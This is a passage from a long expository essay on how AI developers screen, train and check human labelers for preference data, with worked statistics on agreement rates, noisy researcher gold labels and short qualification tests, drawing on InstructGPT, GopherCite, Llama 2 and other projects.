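A group's standard can drift when new labelers join or experienced ones change how they judge. To check for this, the researchers included comparisons in most batches between a human reference summary and one from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. They tracked how often labelers preferred the reference. If this rate changes while the sources stay the same, the labelers' standard has probably changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, within the noise.

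This check takes little extra effort because nobody has to decide which summary is right, and the comparisons also serve as training data. But it would miss a small drift, because with 400 such comparisons in a batch and an even split, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. It could also miss a large drift if the effects balanced out. For example, labelers who came to care more about brevity and less about accuracy might prefer the human summaries as often as before. The team also replaced its baseline during the project, and the training data pairs human summaries with four successive versions, so a change in the rate was informative only while the same version was in use.

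### Onboarding in other projects

Few projects have documented their training in this much detail. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined machine-learning papers and found 45 with original human labels, of which only seven gave any details of how labelers practiced the task with feedback beforehand. OpenAI varied the method in later projects. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeler often gave the first detailed feedback, and the first could reply to defend an unusual answer if there was a good reason for it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a lighter process, with instructions and discussion over Slack, occasional quality checks, and about 5% of tasks shared among ten labelers.

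Recent projects still train annotators on items with reference labels. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, had annotators judge 100 items with gold labels, then gave them individual reports and group debriefings. Only those who agreed with expert labels often enough went on to regular work. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural responses sound in 47 languages, used live training sessions and practice tests that the researchers had labeled in advance. Annotators who scored below 80% had to retrain. The tests used English examples, so passing showed that an annotator understood the categories but was much weaker evidence of their judgment in another language.

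The crowdsourcing system Cicero (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) combined teaching and testing in a quiz. Workers judged whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The guidelines contain conventions that workers could not be expected to guess. For example, annotators may assume that people who hold national office have lived in the country they serve, but may not assume the same about city officials and their cities. At first, the researchers gave workers instructions and one practice problem, and many didn't understand the rules. Selecting workers by their answers to gold questions did not solve this, because it did not teach them the rules.

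The researchers then placed questions between the instructions, so that workers applied each rule as soon as they read it, and gave feedback on every answer. The training ended with six simple questions. Workers who failed could repeat the training once, with the questions in a different order, and had to leave if they failed again. Another exercise taught workers to recognize a good argument, because the next stage of Cicero paired workers who disagreed and had them debate the answer.

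Debate raised workers' accuracy on the disputed questions by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for reading a single opposing argument. On new questions afterward, workers who had debated scored 73.9% and workers who had seen no arguments scored 66.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's chat room and video calls may likewise have settled the comparison under discussion without much improving labelers' judgment on later ones. Debate was also slow, at nearly four minutes per discussion. Chen and colleagues thought that for ordinary training data, skipping most quality control and collecting a larger number of noisy labels could be more cost-effective, which fits the 2020 finding on filtering.

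Cicero's quiz had an advantage over OpenAI's feedback because written conventions defined the right answers, so teaching those conventions made the labels more valid by definition. Stiennon and colleagues had no written rule for deciding whether essence should outweigh accuracy in a particular post.

When the rater is a language model, developers can put the worked examples in its prompt. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large preference dataset this way. To label each comparison, their system retrieved similar human-checked comparisons, showed them with their labels to several language models, and combined the models' answers. Unlike a trained labeler, a model used this way doesn't retain the examples, so the system has to supply examples each time.

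The researchers measured the effect by training reward models on the resulting data and averaging their scores across benchmarks. Labels from language models that were given no examples raised the starting score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Giving the models similar, human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. Filtering the data with human annotators raised the starting score by 2.3 points, so the examples provided only part of the benefit of human annotation.

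A separate test suggests that the human advantage came mostly from giving annotators better ways to find out which response was right. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need, and 3.2 points when they also followed the full procedure, which let them use search engines and other language models and required them to check facts and run code. Some of these benchmarks test whether an answer is correct, so they are better evidence of validity than a rate of agreement with the research team.

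## When researchers label the same comparisons and disagree

An agreement rate counts every disagreement with a researcher as the labeler's mistake, but researchers can also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, two researchers comparing the same pair of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the same one 73% of the time, with a standard error of four points. Labelers matched a researcher 77% of the time. The difference is smaller than its own standard error, so it doesn't show that labelers agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. The similar rates do suggest that a researcher who took the labelers' test would have scored about the same as the labelers.

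Stiennon and colleagues report that they agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed. They thought much of the noise came from the comparisons being difficult and subjective. Difficulty and subjectivity cause separate problems for anyone who uses researcher labels as a test, because a researcher may miss the better summary in a difficult comparison, while a subjective comparison may not have one.

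### What a noisy standard does to a labeler's score

The agreement rates allow a rough estimate of how often the researchers were wrong. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each researcher finds it with probability r, and that mistakes are independent and equally likely whichever summary is better. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

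r² + (1 − r)²

For this to equal 0.73, r must be about 0.84. A labeler who is right with probability a agrees with a researcher with probability

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the researchers' accuracy, r, is 0.84, an agreement rate of 77% implies that the labelers' accuracy, a, is about 0.90. The labelers would then have been more accurate than the researchers checking them, and when a labeler and a researcher disagreed, the researcher would have been wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

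A perfect labeler would agree with a researcher only when the researcher was right, so their expected score is 84%. Anyone who consistently scored higher would have to share some of the researchers' mistakes. A perfect labeler's expected score is lower on hard comparisons, where researchers agree with each other less often. Agreement of 65% between researchers implies that they are right 77% of the time, and agreement of 80% implies that they are right 89% of the time. On a screening test of 20 of the hardest comparisons with a pass mark of 16, a perfect labeler would fail nearly half the time.

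These estimates depend heavily on the 73% figure, which is uncertain. The table shows how they change if the true rate is one or two standard errors away from 73%, with labeler–researcher agreement held at 77%.

| Agreement between researchers | Researcher accuracy (also a perfect labeler's score) | Implied labeler accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 69% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 73% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
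| 77% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 81% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The labelers could therefore have been almost perfect or slightly worse than the researchers.

In the training set, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers 73% of the time. The same equations give an accuracy of 83% for labelers and 85% for researchers. This second set of comparisons gives some support to the ceiling of about 84%, but not to the idea that labelers were more accurate than the researchers. Statistical methods that estimate accuracy without gold labels build on similar reasoning.

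### Mistakes that researchers share

The calculation overestimates researchers' accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they all favor fuller summaries too much, and this leads them all to the wrong answer on the same 20% of comparisons. If their other mistakes are independent, an agreement rate of 73% means they are right on only 63% of comparisons, not 84%.

Labelers who had picked up the same weakness and agreed with researchers 77% of the time would be right on about 70% of comparisons. A perfect labeler would match a researcher only 63% of the time and would look like one of the worst in the pool. The agreement rates are the same in both situations, so a project can't use them to tell which one it is in. The standard errors don't account for this possibility either, because they measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of comparisons.

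Uneven difficulty has a milder effect. If researchers are always right on some comparisons and guess on the rest, 73% agreement means they are right 73% of the time, so a perfect labeler would score 73%. As long as researchers' mistakes on any given comparison are independent, the ceiling is at most 84%.

In these equations, the right answer on matters of taste is the one that researchers would usually give. A researcher with an unusual but defensible view of brevity would count as inaccurate, and so would a labeler who shared it.

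### Agreement after discussion

Researchers who have just discussed a comparison no longer make independent mistakes. One may have pointed out a detail the other had missed, or one may simply have given way. The first formula assumes independence, so the 97% accuracy it gives for the 95% agreement rate on discussed comparisons isn't reliable.

Two benchmarks from November 2026 report similar increases in agreement. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three PhD-level annotators rank sets of two to four research reports written by AI systems. The reports in each set were close in length and in the scores that AI judges had given them, so many of the choices were probably hard. The annotators first ranked the reports independently, then discussed any set on which they differed. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The researchers discarded any set on which the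 annotators still disagreed, because each report might have its own strengths and none might be clearly best.

Most of these reports were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, so a reader could easily overlook something a colleague noticed. Some of the gain may therefore be real improvement. But Liu and colleagues don't report whether people outside the discussion preferred the agreed rankings to the original ones.

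In the other benchmark, *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026), two annotators scored how well AI answers followed a user's known working preferences, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their independent scores had a weighted kappa of 0.27. The annotators then discussed where the boundaries between scores should lie and rescored the same answers, which raised kappa to 0.72. Yang and Liu note that the second figure does not measure reliability on new answers.

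An AI judge that took no part in the discussion had a kappa of only 0.52 with one annotator and 0.53 with the other. There are no matching figures from before the discussion, so the annotators may have moved toward the judge or away from it. Even after the discussion, when answers required specialist knowledge, the annotator without that knowledge gave higher scores than the other, because agreeing on the criteria for a 2 doesn't ensure that both annotators can tell whether an answer meets them.

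Agreement can rise this much without any discussion. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, 12 candidate annotators each labeled 34 messages, then saw the reference labels and revised their own. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The paper warns that the second figure measures how candidates responded to the reference and is not evidence of independent agreement. The same warning applies when a labeler relabels a comparison after learning a researcher's answer.

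### Testing discussion on people who were not in the room

A fairer test compares groups that talked separately. Agreement between the groups should improve if discussion helps people find better answers, but not if it only makes them conform to their own group's view.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came close to running this test in *TASTE*, a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. To build it, they had ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field score proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair.

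| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement with the other pair before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Across all preferences, discussion did not bring the pairs any closer, and both rates were near the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion added something beyond averaging.

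That may be right, but the 68% figure rests on only 65 comparisons, so its standard error is about six points, even before allowing for the same people and proposals appearing repeatedly. Researchers could also revise their confidence, so the strong preferences after discussion were not all the same ones as before. Agreement on weak and medium preferences fell, which might happen if discussion mainly helped researchers recognize which of their preferences were shaky. That would be useful for choosing gold labels, but it would not mean that discussion had improved their judgments.

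The team also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both problems. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Discussion might improve these predictions, but only experiments could settle them. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Agreeing on the weights would have given them a common policy, but not necessarily more accurate judgments of the proposals.

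In one of these discussions, a researcher favored a proposal because it was a simple first step that other work could build on, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They kept their rankings almost unchanged, and recording their disagreement gave the team more information than forcing a consensus would have.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Much of the rise from 53% comes from keeping only the clearest preferences, so 77% is not the rate at which experts agree about research proposals in general.

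The estimate also depends on how the team calculated it. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. A few proposals appeared in many pairs, and without the four most common ones agreement was about 70%. One researcher supplied roughly 40% of the gold labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste. On 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers contradicted the gold label. Nobody could expect to reach 100%, so the 60% scored by the best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, should be compared with the experts' 70–83%.

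### Criteria that change during grading

Researchers can also disagree with their own earlier labels. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models grade a model's output as good or bad. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. Many participants changed their criteria as they worked, and some wanted to change grades they had already given.

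Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. This would make the grades look more reliable but reflect the participant's opinion less accurately.

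Shankar and colleagues doubted that participants' criteria would have settled with more grading, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. The study was short and had nine participants, so it can't show how common such shifts are among researchers who have worked on a task for months.

A gold label records what a researcher thought on a particular day. If the researcher's view changes, a labeler may lose points for giving the answer the researcher would now give. The comparisons OpenAI used to check for drift among labelers would not reveal this, because they did not involve researcher labels. To detect it, researchers would have to relabel some old test items without looking at their first answers.

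### Gold labels from several researchers

The simplest remedy for individual mistakes is to have several researchers label each test item and use the majority answer. If each researcher is right 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. The table shows how this affects the expected scores of three labelers.

| Researchers per item | Perfect labeler | Labeler who is right 90% of the time | Labeler who is right 70% of the time |
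|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 77% | 64% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 87% | 69% |

The gap between the good labeler and the mediocre one is 14 points when one researcher labels each item and 17 points when three do, so a test of the same length distinguishes them better with three. Going from three researchers to five adds much less. Having several researchers label each test item may be a better use of their time than it looks, because the item can be used on every applicant, while an ordinary training comparison is labeled only once.

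Extra labels will add little unless researchers label the items before discussing them. Even independent labels do not remove mistakes that all the researchers share. In the earlier example, every researcher was wrong on the same 20% of comparisons, so a perfect labeler could not score above 80%, however many researchers labeled each item.

When several researchers label each item, a project can also measure how well a single researcher does on the test. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared individual reviewers' rankings of research proposals with a panel's average ranking. Reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order as the panel 83.1% of the time. One AI judge did so 80.5% of the time, which is close to the human rate even though it is well below 100%. A project that screens labelers could likewise base its pass mark on how often individual researchers agree with the majority, provided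 that it leaves each researcher's own label out of the majority when scoring that researcher.

Researchers should also write down why they chose each answer. If two of them disagree because one overlooked a false statement, they can correct the label. If they disagree because one cares more about brevity, they can decide on a policy and add it to the instructions, so labelers can learn it before the test. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a similar process in which small groups of crowdworkers discussed items they had judged differently and wrote guidelines for later annotators. This added five guidelines to the instructions for judging toxic comments and six to those for judging how similar two words are. A written guideline may still reflect its writers' taste, but others can read it and object.

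Some disagreements will remain, and those comparisons don't belong in a test that decides who gets hired. If three independent researchers are each right 84% of the time, all three will agree on about 60% of items, and their answer will be right on 99% of those. Dropping the other 40% would protect labelers from nearly all mistakes that researchers make individually, but not from mistakes they share. If the researchers shared the common preference for fuller summaries, more than a third of their unanimous labels would be wrong.

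Dropping contested items also makes the test easier, so a high score is weaker evidence of how well someone handles close calls. Researchers could still use these items in practice sessions, where they can ask labelers to explain their choices without marking either answer wrong. A labeler who notices something that all three researchers missed could then point it out.

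## InstructGPT's screening test and the tests that followed

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Its labelers judged responses to a much wider range of prompts than the summarization labelers had seen. Most of the prompts came from customers, and some touched on controversial or sensitive topics. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It wanted people who could spot potentially harmful responses and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so it tested applicants before hiring them.

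### What the four criteria selected for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists four criteria:

| What applicants did | How the researchers assessed it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive prompts and responses | Agreement with researcher labels | 75% |
| Ranked several responses to a prompt by overall quality | Agreement with researcher labels | 75% |
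| Wrote responses to sensitive prompts that needed nuance | Average of the researchers' ratings | 6 out of 7 |
| Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | Subjective judgment | None |

The researchers also made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized data, because the last criterion had no score. They don't report how many people applied or how many items each part of the test contained.

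The flagging task tested both how carefully applicants read and whether they agreed with the researchers about what was sensitive. The researchers counted text as sensitive if it could provoke strong negative feelings, for example by being violent, sexual, judgmental or political. An applicant who missed a slur in a long response was not reading carefully enough, but one who left a mild joke about politicians unflagged may have read it carefully and drawn the line elsewhere. The 75% cutoff is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the material was sensitive. If a quarter of it was, an applicant could have reached 75% by flagging nothing.

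Ranking mainly tested whether applicants shared the researchers' idea of quality, although careful reading would have helped when a response contained a plain error. OpenAI also changed its definition of quality between stages, telling labelers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An applicant who preferred an accurate response to a more useful one could therefore have agreed with a researcher under the evaluation policy and disagreed under the training policy. The researchers don't say which policy they followed when they ranked the test responses.

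The writing task tested skill, but applicants also had to share the researchers' sense of what a tactful answer looked like. The job included writing example responses for the model to imitate. It is less obvious that good writers are good judges of other people's writing, but Anthropic also chose labelers by their writing for its 2022 assistant.

The last criterion was meant to bring in people from varied backgrounds. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. It did not check their answers, so the question may have favored confident people over knowledgeable ones. Of the 19 labelers who later answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Without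 the same figures for applicants, we can't tell how the question affected this mix.

This criterion also conflicted with the flagging test. Suppose an applicant normally agrees with the researchers on 80% of items, but a 50-item test includes five insults that the applicant recognizes and the researchers missed. The applicant would lose all five points and could expect about 36 of the other 45, for a score of 72%. The applicant would have fallen below the cutoff because of knowledge that OpenAI hoped to gain by hiring widely.

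Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive text, but labelers marked only about 7% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as having sensitive content. The ranking task was therefore the only part of the test that resembled most of the comparisons labelers later made. The emphasis on sensitive text may still have been sensible, since a few bad labels on dangerous requests could matter more than many mediocre ones on story ideas.

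### How often a short test chooses the wrong people

Even if 75% agreement was the right standard, a short test would often misjudge who met it. Take a hypothetical test of 50 independent comparisons. Since 75% of 50 is 37.5, an applicant needs 38 matches to pass. If p is the share of comparisons on which the applicant would match the researchers in the long run, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(50, k) p^k (1 − p)^(50 − k), for k from 38 to 50

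where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k comparisons match. A labeler whose true agreement rate is 70% passes about 22% of the time. One whose true rate is 80% fails about 19% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths.

| Items | Matches needed | A 70% labeler passes | An 80% labeler fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 42% | 20% |
| 50 | 38 | 22% | 19% |
| 100 | 75 | 16% | 9% |
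| 200 | 150 | 7% | 3% |

A score near 75% has a standard error of about six percentage points with 50 items and three with 200, so halving the error takes four times as many items. A project can save money by giving extra items only to applicants who score near the cutoff, since more items are unlikely to change the decision about anyone else.

The makeup of the applicant pool matters as much as the length of the test. If half the applicants have a true rate of 70% and half have a rate of 80%, about 21% of those who pass the 50-item test will be from the weaker group. If four in five applicants are from the weaker group, they will make up slightly more than half of those who pass. A 200-item test would reduce that share to about 22%. A developer who recruits from a large, mixed pool therefore needs a longer test than one who starts with people who have already done similar work well.

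An applicant who ranks four responses to each of ten prompts makes 60 pairwise comparisons, six per prompt. But an applicant who misreads a prompt will probably get several of its comparisons wrong. If the correlation between comparisons from the same prompt is 0.2, the 60 comparisons provide only as much information as 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.2), or 30, independent ones. Adding prompts therefore improves such a test more than adding responses to each prompt.

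These calculations use the researchers' labels as the standard, so they show how often a test is wrong about an applicant's agreement with the researchers. When the aim is to find good judges, noise in the researchers' own labels adds further error.

### Higher pass marks

In March 2022, the same month that OpenAI published its account of InstructGPT, DeepMind published *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, which describes GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports its answers with quotations. DeepMind tested 100 crowdworkers on 20 comparisons that its researchers had also rated. To pass, a worker had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on which answer was better, and also on whether answers were plausible and supported by the quotation. Twenty-four passed. After three more rounds of recruitment, DeepMind had a pool of 113 "super raters",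 who produced all of the training data.

Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes four tests for annotators. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on its first part to continue and an average score of 4 on the other two parts. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for their writing. In the third, they graded and ranked responses in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already answered, and passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26. In the last, they wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4 to pass.

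Very short tests are still in use. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of how safely AI tutors teach, screened crowdworkers by having them judge whether ten conversations had been given the right risk category. The pass mark was about eight, and 24 of 33 recruits passed. Someone guessing on ten yes-or-no questions would score eight or more about 5% of the time.

The next table compares how strict these pass marks are. It treats the items as independent and considers only one agreement score at a time.

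| Test | Pass mark | True rate of 70% | True rate of 80% | True rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTutors* | 8 of 10 | 38% pass | 68% pass | 93% pass |
| GopherCite, preferences | 17 of 20 | 11% pass | 41% pass | 87% pass |
| *Llama 2*, third test | 27 of 31 | 2% pass | 23% pass | 81% pass |
| Hypothetical 75% cutoff | 38 of 50 | 22% pass | 81% pass | Over 99% pass |

A high pass mark compensates for a short test by keeping out nearly all weak applicants, but it also rejects many good ones. That may be reasonable when applicants are plentiful, because rejecting a good applicant wastes only some of the developer's recruitment effort, while a weak applicant who passes may produce thousands of labels.

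Meta's other tests would have rejected more good candidates. Someone with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 41% chance of passing them all. InstructGPT's soft cutoffs let the researchers avoid some of these rejections by excusing a near miss on one criterion if the applicant did well on the others. But a subjective choice is hard for another team to repeat, and it gave the researchers another opportunity to favor people who thought as they did.

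Very high agreement may also partly reflect the choice of questions. If Meta's staff had disagreed with one another as often as OpenAI's summarization researchers did, even an excellent judge would have struggled to match them on 27 of 31 questions. The candidates who passed probably had fairly clear-cut questions, had some luck, or judged unusually like the staff. Meta collected answers from several team members but doesn't explain how it combined them, and it gives no pass rates.

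### Rankings, written reasons and correlations

Some projects choose the best scorers instead of setting a pass mark. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which developed a way to simulate human feedback with language models, tested annotators on 25 comparisons where most of its five student authors had agreed on the answer. The researchers kept the 16 annotators whose answers matched theirs most often. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, less often than any of the others' did.

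Choosing the top scorers makes a group look better than it is. Suppose 100 applicants all have a true agreement rate of 70%. Their scores on a 25-item test will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The top 16 will average roughly 84% on the test, then fall back to 70% once they start work. A second test on new items would reveal the drop, so developers should use it, rather than the selection scores, to estimate the quality of their labelers.

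*PLLuM*, the Polish project, had its 70 outside applicants rate responses, correct errors, write better answers where the model's were inadequate, and explain low ratings or corrections briefly in writing. It chose among them by how consistent they were with gold labels, how clearly they justified their decisions and how well they knew the subject. Unlike an agreement rate, written reasons can show whether an applicant missed an error or noticed it and preferred the response anyway.

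The chosen annotators then completed the pilot round of 100 gold-labeled items, with feedback, before a final decision on whether they could start regular work. With 100 items, the standard error for someone who agrees 80% of the time is four percentage points, compared with nine on a 20-item test. But PLLuM's researchers don't state their agreement thresholds, or whether they based the decision on scores from before or after feedback. If annotators had already seen the answers, a high score would be weaker evidence of how they would judge new items.

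PLLuM also handled sensitive material differently from OpenAI. Outside annotators worked only on neutral prompts, while staff at NASK, one of the institutes that built the models, handled all the controversial or toxic ones after extra training. PLLuM therefore did not need to find 40 people who could handle every kind of prompt, but one institution's staff made all the most contested judgments.

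Some projects collect scores instead of comparisons. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, for example, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers score summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. A screening test for this kind of work could have candidates rate 20 samples that experts have already rated, and pass those whose scores have a correlation of at least 0.65 with the experts' scores on each dimension. Correlation does not penalize someone for being consistently harsh, so a candidate who scored every summary exactly one point below the experts would have a perfect correlation. That seems fair if the scores will only be used to rank summaries, but not if a score of 4 has to mean the same thing from everyone.

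Twenty samples is a small number for this purpose too. By a standard approximation, a candidate whose true correlation with the experts is 0.75 would reach 0.65 on a single dimension about 79% of the time. The candidate would reach it on all four about 39% of the time if the errors were independent, and more often if they tended to occur together.

### Tests of attention and understanding

A developer can also test whether labelers have read the instructions, rather than whether they share the researchers' taste. For DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022), the researchers wrote examples whose answer should have been clear to anyone who understood the task. They used data only from raters who got at least 75% of these right. GopherCite's raters took a similar check in addition to the super rater test. They had to get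 at least three of four easy examples right, and about 85% did.

Such a check can catch someone who is careless or confused, but a short one is easy to pass by luck. Someone who guesses on four two-choice questions will get at least three right 31% of the time. Because the items are easy by design, a good score is also weak evidence of how someone will handle a close comparison.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used this approach for a dataset meant to capture different people's preferences, so selecting annotators who agreed with the researchers would have defeated its purpose. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and the project removed anyone who failed two or more. It also asked annotators to explain their choices, and removed over 350 people across all its checks.

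A limit on the number of failures becomes stricter as people take more tests. An annotator who has a 2% chance of failing any one attention test has a 6% chance of failing at least two out of 20, but a 26% chance of failing at least two out of 50. A limit on the failure rate would be fairer to people who do more work.

### Did screened labelers produce better data?

Researchers can check whether a screening test works by having people who passed and people who failed label the same comparisons, then seeing whose labels are better. The accounts of InstructGPT, Llama 2 and PLLuM don't report this comparison for their training data. For GopherCite, DeepMind used super raters, who had passed a stricter test, and a wider pool checked only for attention, but the two groups mostly did different work. The super raters produced the training data and evaluated one set of questions, while the wider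 pool evaluated two others. The number of raters per example also differed (three super raters or six from the wider pool), so the results cannot show what the stricter test added.

*Needle in a Haystack* (2022) screened 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in two steps for judging summaries, and only 12 qualified. In a longer task, these workers agreed with one another more than experts did. They also did better than a statistical filter that discarded poor annotations after the work was done. This is reasonable evidence that a test can find reliable people in advance, but weaker evidence that their judgments were right. The researchers treat agreement and correctness as separate goals.

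*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), which studied images of people digitally dressed in different clothes, filtered annotators after they had done the work. It removed those who failed simple test items, gave the same answer to more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This cut about 1.15 million annotations to 480,000. It then dropped the sets of tasks on which agreement remained low. Average chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550, but some increase was inevitable because the filters removed disagreement directly. The figures don't show whether the remaining annotators judged the images better.

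*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of judgments by language models, reports that its main result moved from 72.4% to 72.3% when the researchers put an excluded annotator back. That is reassuring about the study's conclusion, but we learn little from it about screening, since the annotator had contributed only 14 reviews, compared with 933 from everyone else. The study's safeguard may be more useful to other projects. A separate team decided whom to exclude, and could do so only on grounds unrelated to the two metrics the study compared, so the researchers could not improve their results by removing people who disagreed with them.

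A better experiment would also hire a random sample of the applicants who failed the test. Both groups would label the same new comparisons, and people who had not helped write the test would judge the labels, using checkable facts where possible. A project that hires only applicants who passed can compare only people who scored well, which makes it hard to see whether the scores predicted anything. OpenAI hired some labelers for InstructGPT without screening them, but it had them evaluate finished models and used none of their labels for training.

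## Testing InstructGPT on labelers outside its training group

OpenAI used its unscreened labelers to check whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the people who trained it. These labelers came from the same two vendors as the training labelers but had supplied none of the training data. The experiment measured which model they preferred overall. In a separate experiment, OpenAI tested whether reward models could predict individual choices by labelers whose comparisons the models had never trained on. Unlike the first group, these labelers had all passed the screening test.

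### Which model people preferred

The unscreened labelers compared responses from GPT-3 and several versions of InstructGPT with those of a common baseline, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only to imitate labelers' example responses. Like the training labelers, they strongly favored InstructGPT over GPT-3 at every model size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI concluded that InstructGPT had not simply adapted to its training labelers' preferences.

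This test clearly improved on the 2019 project, in which the same pool of labelers trained and judged the model. It shows that people OpenAI had not chosen for agreeing with its researchers could also see the improvement. But GPT-3 was easy to beat, and labelers didn't always need to share OpenAI's taste to prefer InstructGPT's output. In one example OpenAI chose as an illustration, a prompt asked in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

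The researchers influenced the unscreened labelers too. OpenAI's instructions for these evaluations defined helpful, truthful and harmless responses, and explained when to prefer a much more helpful response to a slightly more truthful one. Anyone who followed them would have applied some of the researchers' priorities. The result is therefore better evidence that InstructGPT's appeal didn't depend on screening than that it didn't depend on the researchers' priorities.

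Two groups of labelers can also have the same overall win rate and still disagree on many comparisons. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. Suppose another group also prefers InstructGPT in 71% of the same comparisons. The two groups could still disagree on as many as 58% of them, if each group chose InstructGPT's response whenever the other rejected it. If both win rates were 85%, the groups could disagree on at most 30%. Real groups would probably disagree much less, but the win rates alone can't show that.

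### Predicting individual choices

For the other experiment, OpenAI split its training labelers into five groups that had produced roughly equal amounts of data. It trained a reward model on four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until it had left out each group once. It did all of this with three random seeds. The reward models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of choices by the group they had not trained on, and 72.4 ± 0.4% of choices by the labelers they had. (An appendix attaches the terms "inter-group" and "intra-group" to these figures the wrong way round, but the main text is clear.)

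The 2.8-point drop suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences the labelers shared. Because OpenAI left out each group in turn, the drop is unlikely to come from one group having harder comparisons.

The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they shared a standard and made independent mistakes, each was right about 84% of the time, and a reward model that matched their standard perfectly would predict 84% of their choices. The actual models fell well short of that even on the labelers they were trained on, so most of their avoidable errors did not come from the switch to new labelers.

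Everyone in this experiment had passed the same screening test, which favored people who ranked responses as the researchers did. This may partly explain why the drop was so small. OpenAI described the result as applying to labelers drawn from the same set as the training labelers. It is not direct evidence about unscreened labelers, let alone the public.

OpenAI reports only win rates and an agreement rate for the unscreened labelers. It could have connected the two experiments by also using its reward models to predict these labelers' individual choices. Accuracy near 70% would have meant that the models predicted their choices about as well as those of the labelers OpenAI had selected.

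### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more

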